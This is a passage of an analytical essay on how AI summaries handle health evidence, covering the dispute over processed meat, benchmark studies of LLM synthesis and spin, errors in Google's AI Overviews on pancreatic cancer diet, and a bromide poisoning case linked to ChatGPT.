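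They also graded observational studies differently. NutriRECS used GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials normally start at high and observational studies at low. Raters mark evidence down for problems such as biased methods, imprecise estimates or inconsistent results, and can mark observational evidence up if the effect is large or clearly grows with the dose. Since the estimated effects of meat are small, the observational evidence was likely to be rated low. IARC's experts gave most weight to large studies that had followed people for years, and judged the evidence on processed meat and colorectal cancer "sufficient".

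Other reviewers use other scales. Meinilä and Virtanen (2024), in *Meat and meat products*, a review for the Nordic dietary recommendations, applied criteria from the World Cancer Research Fund and rated the quality of the existing systematic reviews as critically low on average. *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat* rates evidence from one to five stars, with two stars meaning weak evidence of an association. Readers therefore learn very little from a summary that mentions "weak evidence" or a "weak recommendation" without naming the scale.

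NutriRECS argued that if meat were the cause, studies of meat itself should show larger differences than studies of whole diets. The table shows the reverse, which the panel took as a further reason for doubt. This argument is not strong, because people whose diets are low in meat differ from others in many ways. If several of those differences each matter a little, whole diets will show the larger effect even if meat does some harm. Johnston and colleagues concede that a very small causal effect remains possible.

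Finally, the panel gave weight to what people want. It reviewed 54 articles on attitudes to meat and found that most meat eaters enjoy it and don't want to eat less. But it rated this evidence as low-certainty too, partly because the studies had not asked about the specific health benefits that might persuade people to eat less. The panel was therefore partly guessing what informed people would choose.

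### Objections to NutriRECS

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that 12 fewer cases of diabetes per 1,000 people is not trivial for a whole country, especially when added to the reductions in other diseases. By the panel's figures, about 83 people would have to eat three fewer servings of processed meat a week for nearly 11 years to prevent one case, assuming that meat is the cause. The panel replies that it was advising individuals and that earlier guidelines had not made clear how small the absolute effects were. That is fair, but advice meant for individuals cannot simply be adopted by governments as public health policy.

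Another objection concerns how the journal described the randomised trials. In a statement quoted by The Cancer Letter, it said that 12 trials with about 54,000 participants had found no significant or important link between meat and heart disease, diabetes or cancer. Most of those participants came from the Women's Health Initiative, which, as EBSCO points out, tested a low-fat diet. Women on the diet reported eating only 1.4 fewer servings of meat, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect of meat. The panel found no trials with a usable difference in processed meat intake. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge these limits in the guideline, but a reader would not learn of them from the journal's statement.

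Researchers at Harvard argued that the panel had judged the evidence by the wrong criteria. According to *Experts Recommend Dietary Guidelines Exclude Red and Processed Meat* (2020) from PCRM, a group that campaigns for plant-based diets, they reassessed the evidence using criteria they considered more suitable and found that meat was closely linked to diabetes and earlier death. They have a point, since the panel itself doubts that adequate trials are possible. Without such trials, GRADE may never rate the evidence highly, even if meat does cause these harms. But the difficulty of running trials doesn't make the observational studies more reliable.

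Critics also pointed out that the lead author had previously received funding from the International Life Sciences Institute, a food industry group. The guideline had no outside funding, and the panel's disclosure forms covered the previous three years. The lead author's earlier funding is a reason to check the panel's reasoning carefully, but it doesn't show that any of the numbers are wrong.

### Two true summaries and a better one

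The following summaries are constructed examples. Here is one that an AI system could write about processed meat:

> Yes, processed meat is bad for you. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies it as carcinogenic, and each 50 g eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%. A 2019 review of studies with millions of participants also linked eating less of it to fewer cases of diabetes and fewer deaths from cancer.

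And here is another:

> You don't need to cut down on processed meat. In 2019 an independent panel reviewed studies of millions of people and suggested that adults keep eating as much as they do now. The World Health Organization's cancer agency also says that the risk to an individual is small.

Both summaries draw on the same two groups of experts, and a fact-checker who followed the links would find support for every sentence except the opening ones. But the first summary uses the NutriRECS numbers and leaves out the advice, and the second uses IARC's reassurance and leaves out the classification, so a reader of either one doesn't learn that there is a dispute.

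Human writers oversimplify this dispute too. Mayo Clinic's *Does reduction in red meat consumption improve health?* asks why the panel concluded that eating less meat "does not improve health". The panel thought that a benefit was unlikely and would be small, but did not rule it out.

A better summary could read:

> Expert bodies disagree about processed meat. Studies that follow people for years link eating 50 g a day (about one hot dog) to an 18% higher risk of colorectal cancer, or roughly 9 extra cases per 1,000 people over a lifetime. The World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded that processed meat causes cancer, and most guidelines advise limiting it. In 2019 the NutriRECS panel found similarly small differences but doubted that meat was the cause. It voted 11 to 3 to suggest that adults keep eating as much meat as they do now, reasoning that the benefit of eating less is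 small and uncertain and that most meat eaters enjoy meat. You would probably gain little by giving it up, so cutting down is an easy precaution if you would hardly miss it, but may not be worthwhile if you would miss it a lot.

An AI Overview may not have room for all that, but lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out the dispute, which fits into one sentence: "Most guidelines advise limiting processed meat because of a small increase in bowel cancer risk, but one 2019 panel found the evidence too weak to advise cutting down."

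### Can language models combine conflicting studies?

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, were among the first to test this. They used about 2,600 systematic reviews from Cochrane, a non-profit that pools the results of medical trials. Each model wrote a conclusion from the trial reports, and a separate program judged whether that conclusion reported a significant effect. GPT-4's conclusions matched the pooled result 64% of the time. The program was crude, since even the human reviewers' conclusions scored only 69%.

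The researchers then took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed enough trials to reverse the pooled result, which should have reversed the summaries' conclusions too. GPT-4's conclusions matched the new result only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Changing the order of the trials should make no difference, but it often changed the models' conclusions, though GPT-4's less than most. DeYoung and colleagues described the models as too sensitive to the order of the trials and not sensitive enough to their content.

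Later tests of newer models have had similar results. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about them. The model had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether the data were insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions. The models did worst where the right answer was "uncertain", because they tended to choose a more definite answer. Telling them to consider the study design, the participants and the level of evidence did not make them sceptical enough.

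DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41% when none did. This comparison is partly circular because the researchers counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 reached the right answer from that study alone, so the "agreeing" questions were bound to be easier for it.

More recently, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested systems that search for evidence themselves. It reports that, depending on the system, 44.8% to 84.0% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the matching Cochrane review. Some conclusions reversed the effect of a treatment or misstated the quality of the evidence. Nearly all included something the review did not support, but this is less serious because a true statement from a newer study would also count as unsupported.

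None of these tests was specifically about food. Cochrane reviews also mostly pool trials, whereas nutrition research relies more on observational studies, so it may well be harder to summarise.

### Spin in abstracts

Sometimes an abstract's conclusion disagrees with its own results. Researchers call this spin when it presents a treatment as more beneficial than the results justify. In one cancer trial, the difference between two drugs on the main outcome could easily have been chance (p = 0.43), yet the abstract concluded that the new drug was "at least as effective" and slightly favoured. A neutral version of the abstract said that the new drug was not more effective.

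Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, used 30 such abstracts from cancer trials, each paired with a version that earlier researchers had rewritten without spin. They asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. In an earlier experiment with the same abstracts, human experts rated it 0.71 points higher.

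The models also wrote plain-language summaries of both versions. Three LLMs then rated the treatments from these summaries alone, and gave scores 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. No humans rated the summaries, so the effect on the public is unknown.

Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified it correctly 97% of the time, but the average was 67%. When the researchers told models to check for spin before rating the treatment, the gap in ratings fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. The instruction worked less well on 150 abstracts from other fields, including obesity research, for which an LLM had written the neutral versions. Authors and journal editors are to blame for the spin, but developers who know that a simple check reduces its effect have little excuse for not trying it.

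### Retrieval, order and the single answer

An AI search system can report a dispute only if its search finds both sides. *Paper Plain* (August, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research showing that top search results about treatments were more favourable than the medical evidence. For meat, searches for "is processed meat safe" and "processed meat cancer" could easily bring up different pages. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions about 1,476 medicines, giving them sets of research abstracts chosen to be most relevant, most contradictory or least contradictory. Contradictions made the answers less accurate and less consistent. Selecting documents by relevance alone does not prevent this.

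Once the system has found both sides, the order in which they are presented can determine its answer. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small open-weight models yes-or-no health questions along with web pages that answered them correctly or incorrectly. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Pages given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
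| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

When given both pages, the models did no better than when given neither, even in the more favourable order. Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. *HealthContradict* (2025), which introduced the test set, reports that its 920 pairs of pages cover only 81 distinct questions, and larger commercial models may be less sensitive to order. Still, readers cannot see or change the order in which a system receives its pages, but the developer can run the same question with the order reversed and check whether the answer changes.

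A document that states an answer outright can also lead an AI to overlook better evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents on topics other than health, adding one plausible document with a wrong answer to a set of otherwise reliable records. The agents did not consistently check the records when a direct answer was available. A web page headed "Processed meat causes cancer" or "Meat is fine after all" gives a direct answer of this kind, while the certainty ratings are deep inside a long guideline.

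Models are also under pressure to give one answer, which may come from training on human ratings and from deployers who ask for a short, direct reply. Models may have more information about uncertainty than they express. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that researchers could recover the strength of evidence from the models' internal activity but not from the grades the models stated.

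### When one answer is enough

Someone deciding what to eat needs a usable answer, and a list of conflicting authorities may not help. August and colleagues cite a study in which most people could not resolve contradictory online guidance without discussing it with a clinician. Summaries should therefore explain what the disagreement means for readers, without hiding it. The longer summary above gives usable advice, which depends on how much the reader likes meat.

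Often a single conclusion is right. Han and colleagues' experiment includes a pair of pages, one warning that vaping may damage the lungs and the other claiming that it is not harmful at all. Telling readers that "sources disagree" here would be false balance. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), which studied summaries of conflicting historical accounts, recommends instructing models to preserve conflicts but warns that this can create false balance when one side is demonstrably wrong. A single conclusion is also reasonable when small trials scatter around a common result and a careful review has pooled them, or when every serious position leads to the same advice for the reader in question.

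In the dispute over red and processed meat, competent people accept similar numbers but disagree about how much proof to demand and how much a small risk should matter to someone who enjoys eating meat. More evidence might settle the disagreement about proof, but how much the risk matters depends on the reader's own preferences, so an AI summary that favours one side makes that judgement for them.

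A system can also decline to answer. Han and colleagues built a score that combines a model's confidence with an estimate of how likely it is to be confidently wrong, and let the model answer only the questions that scored best. When the incorrect page came first and the model answered about a quarter of the questions, accuracy was 14.4 points higher than with confidence alone, but the other three quarters went unanswered. The researchers also trained the estimate separately for each arrangement of correct and incorrect pages. It worked less well when trained on other arrangements, and in a live search the arrangement is not known in advance.

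## Google's AI Overviews and the diet advice for pancreatic cancer

In early January 2026 the Guardian reported that a Google AI Overview had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists told the newspaper that patients need the opposite advice. According to Search Engine Journal, the Guardian ran various health searches and showed the resulting Overviews to charities, medical experts and patient information groups. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment.

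This error goes further than failing to say which people a finding applies to, because the Overview specifically addressed people with pancreatic cancer and gave them advice that suits other people.

### Why cutting out fat can harm these patients

The pancreas makes enzymes that break down food in the gut, including most of those that digest fat. A tumour can block the duct that carries the enzymes, and an operation may remove part or all of the organ. Without enough enzymes, much of the fat in a meal passes through undigested. The patient gets bloating and diarrhoea, and may lose weight despite eating normally.

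Doctors usually treat the shortage with capsules of replacement enzymes, which the patient takes with food. Most patients can then digest fat again. Fat supplies about 9 kilocalories per gram, compared with about 4 for protein or carbohydrate, so fatty food helps patients with a poor appetite maintain weight without eating as much. Someone who cuts out 40 g of fat a day loses about 360 kilocalories, and a person who already struggles to finish meals may not make that up with bread or fruit. Chemotherapy and major surgery are hard on the body, so doctors may reduce, delay or rule out treatment for a patient who has become too weak.

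Eating less fat is reasonable for many other readers. Guidelines advise most adults to limit saturated fat because it raises the risk of heart disease over decades, and many people would benefit from eating fewer calories. People with pancreatic cancer have more urgent problems than their long-term risk of heart disease. But the bad advice would probably sound right to them, because a patient without enzyme capsules may well feel ill after a fatty meal. Some patients do have to limit greasy food while their enzyme dose is being adjusted, which is a matter for their own dietitian.

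### Google's reply and what it removed

Google told the Guardian that the "vast majority" of Overviews are factual and helpful, and that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots. The objection about screenshots could have some merit, because Google hides part of a long Overview until the reader clicks "Show more", and a screenshot may miss a qualification further down. However, readers who don't click won't see that qualification either.

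Repeating the search later would not settle the matter, because Overviews often change. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared the results of searches repeated on different dates. When both searches produced an Overview, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases. On average, about 16% of all the links across the two versions appeared in both.

A system that is right in the "vast majority" of cases can still be dangerous for a small group, such as people with pancreatic cancer. The specialists described a risk, but nobody knows whether a patient followed the advice. It would be hard to find out, partly because users have no channel for reporting harm, as DeVerna and colleagues point out.

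On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the Overviews for two questions, about the normal range for "liver blood tests" and for "liver function tests". Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) says these Overviews gave ranges without mentioning that normal results depend on factors such as age and sex. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly different wordings could still produce an Overview. A Google spokesperson said the company acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies, but does not comment on individual removals. Google has therefore not said whether it also corrected the advice on pancreatic cancer.

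Overviews still appeared in health searches after the removals. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, and 96.4% produced an Overview. Google also launched the feature in France on 22 July. In *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google*, Mendès France reports that 24 out of 24 Overviews recommended a book on Lyme disease without any warning, although its author defends a view of the illness that 24 medical societies reject. In Britain, 115 health charities and organisations have signed an open letter from the Patient Information Forum about AI-generated health information. The Guardian's Gregory has criticised where Google places its warnings in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*.

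### How Google builds an Overview

According to Google's documentation, as described by Xu and colleagues, Google first decides whether an Overview would add anything to the ordinary results and whether it can be confident of the quality. Google says it withholds Overviews on sensitive or dangerous topics, but it does not publish the criteria. In Xu and colleagues' data, 64.7% of searches phrased as questions produced an Overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches, so a patient who types a full question is more likely to get one than someone who types two keywords.

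The system then retrieves web pages, and a customised version of Google's Gemini model writes a summary based on them, with links to the pages that are supposed to support it. Google's ordinary ranking plays a part in the retrieval, but on average, 29.8% of the websites cited in an Overview did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

Google can evidently also withhold an Overview after writing it. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, found 157 Overviews that were in the code of results pages but not visible on screen. About 16% of the hidden ones had little to do with the search, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Outsiders can't tell what leads Google to withhold an Overview, or whether it ever does so because the advice would harm a particular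 group of patients.

### Checking 98,020 claims against their sources

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, using queries from Google's public lists of trending searches in 19 categories. These produced 7,583 Overviews. An LLM split each Overview into single, checkable claims, then compared every claim with the text of the pages the Overview cited.

Of the 98,020 claims, 84.6% had direct support in a cited page, and 4.4% had support only in broader or vaguer terms. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims. The remaining 4.1% conflicted with the sources, either because a cited page contradicted the claim (2.7%) or because the cited pages contradicted each other (1.4%). The last group includes some cases in which an Overview gave only one side of a disagreement between its sources. For example, the claim that processed meat is harmless could fall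 into this group if an Overview linked to both the cancer agency and the NutriRECS panel, but it might count as fully supported if the Overview linked only to the panel.

Of the Overviews, 41.9% had support for every claim, and 2.7% had support for fewer than half of their claims. The method probably caused some of the apparent failures, because the researchers did not read cited social media pages, and weather forecasts had often changed by the time they collected the page. If social media posts supported every doubtful claim they could have, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The checking seems reliable, since human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed.

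The table shows the results for health and for food and drink.

| | Health | Food and drink | All 19 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 278 | 289 | 55,393 |
| Searches with an Overview | 74 (26.6%) | 71 (24.6%) | 7,583 (13.7%) |
| Credibility of cited sites (0 to 1) | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.732 |
| Credibility of sites on the first page of results | 0.645 | 0.602 | 0.611 |
| Cited links to social media and other unvetted user posts | 10.7% | 18.7% | 14.2% |
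| Claims with support in a cited page | 94.8% | about 86% to 91% | 89.0% |

The other categories' figures imply that between 85.9% and 91.4% of the food and drink claims were supported. Food and drink was not among the five best categories, which all had at least 91.4% of their claims supported. The lowest category had 85.9%, after the researchers set aside weather and other constantly changing information.

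Health ranked highest, and Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter rules to health topics. Even so, an average Overview contains about 13 claims, so a 5% failure rate would mean roughly two unsupported claims for every three Overviews. The health figure also rests on only 74 Overviews, all from trending searches, which few people with a new cancer diagnosis will be making.

The researchers found that the quality of the sources was largely unrelated to how accurately the Overviews reported them. Google therefore can't solve the problem just by choosing better websites, because Gemini can misreport a good page as easily as a poor one. Researchers also disagree about how good the sources are. Xu and colleagues found them more credible than the rest of the first page, where about 41% of links led to user posts, but the credibility scores they used come from ratings of news sites.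 Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages cited in health Overviews with only the top five ordinary results, and found that the cited pages scored slightly lower on four of six criteria, such as whether a page names a qualified author or reviewer.

### What claim-checking misses

The sentence about pancreatic cancer would probably not have counted as an error in this study, because "avoid high-fat foods" is advice. The researchers wanted statements that could be true or false, so they instructed the LLM to leave out "advice, instructions, recommendations to the reader" when it split up the Overviews. The 94.8% for health is therefore weak evidence about the advice in Overviews, which is often the part that matters most in nutrition.

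A more basic problem would remain even if the method covered advice. Here is a constructed example of an answer to the question "Should I eat fat if I have pancreatic cancer?":

The pancreas makes enzymes that help digest fat. Pancreatic cancer can reduce the supply of these enzymes, and undigested fat can cause bloating and diarrhoea. Fried food, cream and cheese are high in fat.

All four claims are true and a good patient leaflet would support each of them, so the answer would score 100% for accuracy. Yet most readers would conclude that they should stop eating cheese, because the answer leaves out the enzyme capsules and the need to avoid losing weight.

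The score doesn't reflect missing caveats because it is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims in the summary. If Google added the sentence about enzyme capsules, the score would go from four out of four to five out of five, so it would stay at 100%. A developer who optimised for this score alone would have no reason to include the caveat, and might prefer short answers because they contain fewer claims that could be unsupported. Xu and colleagues use "omitted" for the reverse problem, claims that appear in the Overview but not in its sources.

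To detect a missing caveat, someone has to decide in advance what a good answer must contain. For a single study, that could be a list of who took part and who was excluded, but for advice to patients, people who know the condition have to decide what to include.

### Food in pregnancy

In an audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy, Hu and colleagues checked whether Overviews suggested consulting a health professional. They ran 1,508 searches from a New York address on 8 and 9 April 2025, and 84% produced a visible Overview. Of these Overviews, 96.6% were highly relevant to the question, but only 11% suggested consulting a professional. The researchers acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for which questions need that suggestion. A pregnant woman asking about a medicine probably needs it, but a parent asking how long baby acne lasts may not.

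They also compared Overviews with featured snippets, boxes that show a passage copied from a single web page. Both appeared for 322 searches and were inconsistent with each other in 32.3% of them. Flat contradictions were rare (1.8%). Most mismatches were in numbers (18.7%), such as the age at which a baby can start cereal, and the rest were in conditions or in how serious a risk was.

Several of the published examples concern food. The Overview included a warning that feta cheese can be unsafe in pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among safe dairy foods. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage, so a useful answer has to specify the type of feta. For ice cream, the Overview specified pasteurised milk and no raw egg, while the snippet covered it only as a sugary treat. The snippet described lunch meat as unsafe, while the Overview described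 it as generally safe, with advice to heat it.

So the Overview gave the more cautious answer on feta and ice cream. The 32.3% is a rate of disagreement and doesn't show how often Overviews were wrong. It does show that Google often gave pregnant women and new parents two different answers on the same page without explaining the difference. Reassuringly, when the researchers rephrased 118 questions to ask whether something was "safe" or "unsafe", the wording made no statistically significant difference to whether the Overview stressed benefits or harms.

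### Grading Overviews against doctors' criteria

Agnoli and colleagues came closer to measuring missing caveats. They took their questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published. Doctors had listed what a good answer to each question should and should not include, and an LLM graded each Overview against those criteria.

The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning signs. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. Where the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of Overviews made at least one such claim. One advised checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Overviews did much better with emergencies, sending people to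 care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time.

The completeness score is probably too low. HealthBench's criteria were designed for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than Overviews, and its questions average 44 words, far more than people usually type into Google. But the accuracy and completeness scores were almost the same for the shorter questions, and leaving things out was the main fault throughout.

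Agnoli and colleagues also estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%), far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the Overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted only the page attached to the particular statement. Agnoli and colleagues also used longer and more complex questions. The lower figure is more relevant to a reader who checks a sentence by clicking the link next to it.

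The degree to which sources supported an overview had practically no relationship with its accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect match). The 9.4% of overviews without any citations scored about as well as those with them. A developer that tests only whether its links support its text will therefore learn very little about whether the text is good medical advice.

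### Is Google the author or only pointing to sources?

Google describes an Overview as a "jumping-off point" and says the information in it is "backed up by top web results". On this view, Google directs people to pages that others have written, as search engines always have, and those writers are responsible for the content. This is partly right. Cited pages support most of the factual claims, at least by Xu and colleagues' count, and some errors start with the source. If a hospital's website told people with pancreatic cancer to stop eating fat and an Overview repeated it, the hospital would deserve a good part of the blame.

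But an Overview is a new piece of writing. A reader can hold a page's author responsible for the words in a featured snippet and Google for choosing them, but no outside publisher wrote or approved the text of an Overview. Accurate pages can also be combined into a misleading answer. In the constructed example above, one page might explain why undigested fat causes diarrhoea and another might list fatty foods. Whoever combined the pages, rather than either publisher, would be responsible for leaving out the enzyme capsules.

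Agnoli and colleagues' results also count against the idea that Google merely points to sources. The researchers suggest that Gemini may rely more on its training than on the retrieved pages, or that the system may write the answer first and then look for matching links. They could not test either explanation, and a third possibility is that the web pages are out of date. If either of the first two is right, the links do not show where the answer came from, and it makes little sense to shift responsibility to the linked pages.

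Google also has much more control over Overviews than publishers do. It decides when an Overview appears, which pages go into it and whether a finished one stays hidden, and it can remove an Overview while leaving every underlying page online. Google says it acts when a summary lacks context, which is a standard for someone who writes summaries. During Xu and colleagues' study, a charity could keep its diet advice out of Overviews only by using settings that also affected how its pages appeared in ordinary search results.

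Google's best defense is that nobody at the company reads an Overview before the user does, so Google is not an author in the way a journalist is. That reduces its blame for a single sentence nobody could have foreseen. It is a weaker excuse for leaving out caveats, a pattern that outsiders have now measured, or for advice about a well-known disease, which Google could have tested with a few specialist dietitians.

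Courts have begun to decide how the law should treat AI Overviews, but for the purpose of blame it seems right to regard Google as their author, while source publishers remain responsible for their own mistakes. Like a company that only links to sources, Google has to check that they are relevant and reputable, but as an author it also has to check that its dietary advice is right for people with pancreatic cancer.

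## The man poisoned by bromide after consulting ChatGPT

Google's advice on pancreatic cancer was bad, but nobody knows whether a patient followed it and was harmed. In the bromide case, the man's doctors documented his injury in detail but never saw the chatbot's answer.

### Three months of sodium bromide

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe his case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. He told staff at first that he took no medicines or supplements. His blood tests were abnormal, although his physical examination was normal.

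The main clue was the anion gap, which doctors calculate by taking sodium, the main positive ion in the blood, and subtracting chloride and bicarbonate, the main negative ones. The result is normally a small positive number. His was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21, which suggested that one of the measurements was wrong. The chloride reading was too high because the laboratory's sensor also reacts to bromide, and more strongly than to chloride, as *Bromisoval-induced bromism with status epilepticus mimicking Wernicke's encephalopathy* explains. A patient with a lot of bromide therefore appears to have too much chloride.

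A blood test for bromide found 1,700 mg per litre, more than 230 times the normal maximum of 7.3 mg. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority, cites cases of infants on bromide medicine who developed skin eruptions or other side effects at lower levels, from 890 to 1,230 mg per litre.

Within a day the man was hallucinating and tried to escape. The doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him fluids, electrolytes and an antipsychotic. Once he had improved, he said he had been reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find only advice on eating less sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced his salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting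 ChatGPT. He spent three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after leaving he was still well without the antipsychotic.

He also ate an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet and was short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. A lack of B12 can cause psychiatric symptoms too, but his blood contained so much bromide that the main diagnosis is hard to doubt.

### Why bromide can replace chloride in cleaning but not in food

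Bromine is just below chlorine in the periodic table. Bromide and chloride ions have the same charge and a similar size, so one can often replace the other in a chemical process. Manufacturers use bromine in dyes, flame retardants and water treatment, according to *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap*.

The same similarity makes bromide harmful to eat, because the body handles it as if it were chloride. Nerve cells have channels that let chloride through, which helps control their electrical activity. Bromide can pass through these channels too and disrupt that activity, as Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* (2026) explains. It also builds up over time, and does so faster in someone who eats little chloride, because the kidneys then hold on to both. *Bromide toxicosis (bromism) secondary to a decreased chloride intake after dietary transition*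 describes a dog that took bromide for epilepsy and developed bromide poisoning after a change of food reduced its chloride. The man was therefore adding bromide while cutting out the chloride that would have helped him get rid of it. Treatment for bromide poisoning includes large amounts of intravenous saline, which is table salt in water.

Doctors once prescribed bromide for insomnia, anxiety and "hysteria", and in the early 20th century it may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. US regulators removed it from medicines between 1975 and 1989. An 1871 medical note, *Bromide of Sodium*, recommends sodium bromide to people with epilepsy as a replacement for salt on bread, butter and eggs, since it tastes "very like common salt". The usual dose was 20 grains three times a day, or about 3.9 g daily. Someone who replaced 5 g of salt a day with the same weight of sodium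 bromide would exceed that dose and get little warning from the taste.

The man's reasoning was already wrong before he considered bromide. He found no advice to avoid chloride because the concerns about salt are mostly about sodium, and the body needs chloride to maintain blood volume and blood pressure. Unlike the salt substitute in the Chinese stroke trial, which cut sodium but kept chloride, his replacement removed the chloride and kept the sodium.

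### What the doctors got when they asked

The man said he had read on ChatGPT that chloride can be swapped for bromide. His doctors thought the swap was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. They had no access to his conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

Eichenberger and colleagues then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They presume that a medical professional would have asked.

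The doctors' exchange with ChatGPT 3.5 shows that it could bring up bromide without a warning, but not that it told anyone to eat it. Their question didn't mention food, and "bromide" would be a good answer for a chemistry student.

Later accounts make the case sound clearer than it was. Live Science says the doctors asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from the diet, which would make its answer much worse. DeVerna and colleagues write that the man switched to bromide "following advice from the AI chatbot", although the case report says only that he had read about the swap there. So people who write about misleading AI summaries can also broaden a claim, and this one makes ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, look more clearly to blame than the evidence allows.

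Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots in October 2026. None of them repeated the bromide mistake, though Illingworth complained about what the answers left out. This was one writer's informal check, and he had to guess at the man's question because nobody has the original. Even if each chatbot still made the mistake once in 20 attempts, all four would avoid it in a single attempt each about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The case had also been in the news for more than a year, so newer models may answer this question well without being more careful about other poisons. Systematic audits are better evidence of how often chatbots make such errors.

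### Did the answer cause the poisoning?

ChatGPT's answer helped cause the poisoning if the man would not have eaten sodium bromide without it. He seems to have decided on his own to avoid chloride, but he could have done that without taking bromide, and he said he read about replacing chloride with bromide in ChatGPT. Although he could have found the same idea on a chemistry website, the answer was probably one of the causes. The only evidence for this is what he remembered while recovering from psychosis.

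How much blame follows depends on words that nobody can now check. The table gives four possibilities and a rough judgement of each.

| What ChatGPT may have written | OpenAI's share of the blame | The man's share |
|---|---|---|
| A suggestion to eat sodium bromide instead of salt | Large | Small, though he could have checked |
| Bromide as a substitute, without a warning, after he mentioned food | Large | Moderate |
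| Bromide as a substitute, without a warning, after a question that did not mention food | Small to moderate | Large |
| Bromide as a substitute, with a clear warning not to eat it | Little or none | Nearly all |

When the doctors ran their own test, they got something like the third row. But the man was thinking about his diet, so he may well have mentioned it, which makes the second row at least as likely.

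Blame also depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the misuse. It could hardly have predicted that a man would try to eliminate chloride from his diet, which is a very unusual plan. But it didn't need to predict that. It only had to expect that some people who ask about replacing a chemical will be thinking of eating the replacement. Table salt is the most familiar chloride there is, and the dangers of bromide had been in medical books for generations. A developer cannot test every possible substitution, but it can test whether its model warns people when it names a poisonous substance in reply to a question that might be about food. (Courts apply their own tests of fault and defect.)

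A careful answer would have asked what the substitute was for, and would not have left the warning until the user replied. Here is a constructed example:

> Is this for food, cleaning or a chemistry problem? Bromide can replace chloride in some industrial uses, but it isn't safe to eat because it builds up in the body and can cause hallucinations. If you want a healthier diet, sodium is the part of salt to cut down on. You need some chloride.

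A one-sentence warning seems well worth including for a poison that looks and tastes like salt, even if it would slightly annoy a chemistry student. But if chatbots attached a warning to every answer about chemicals, people would soon stop reading the warnings.

### The man's own share

The man made several bad decisions. He took the lack of advice about chloride as a sign that researchers had overlooked something, when more likely no advice was needed. He bought a chemical online and ate it daily without, as far as the report shows, asking a doctor or pharmacist. He did not stop despite recently noticing acne, fatigue, insomnia, thirst and slight unsteadiness. His training in nutrition makes this harder to excuse, although it may have given him the confidence to experiment. Bromide impairs thinking, so he deserves less blame for continuing to take it than for starting.

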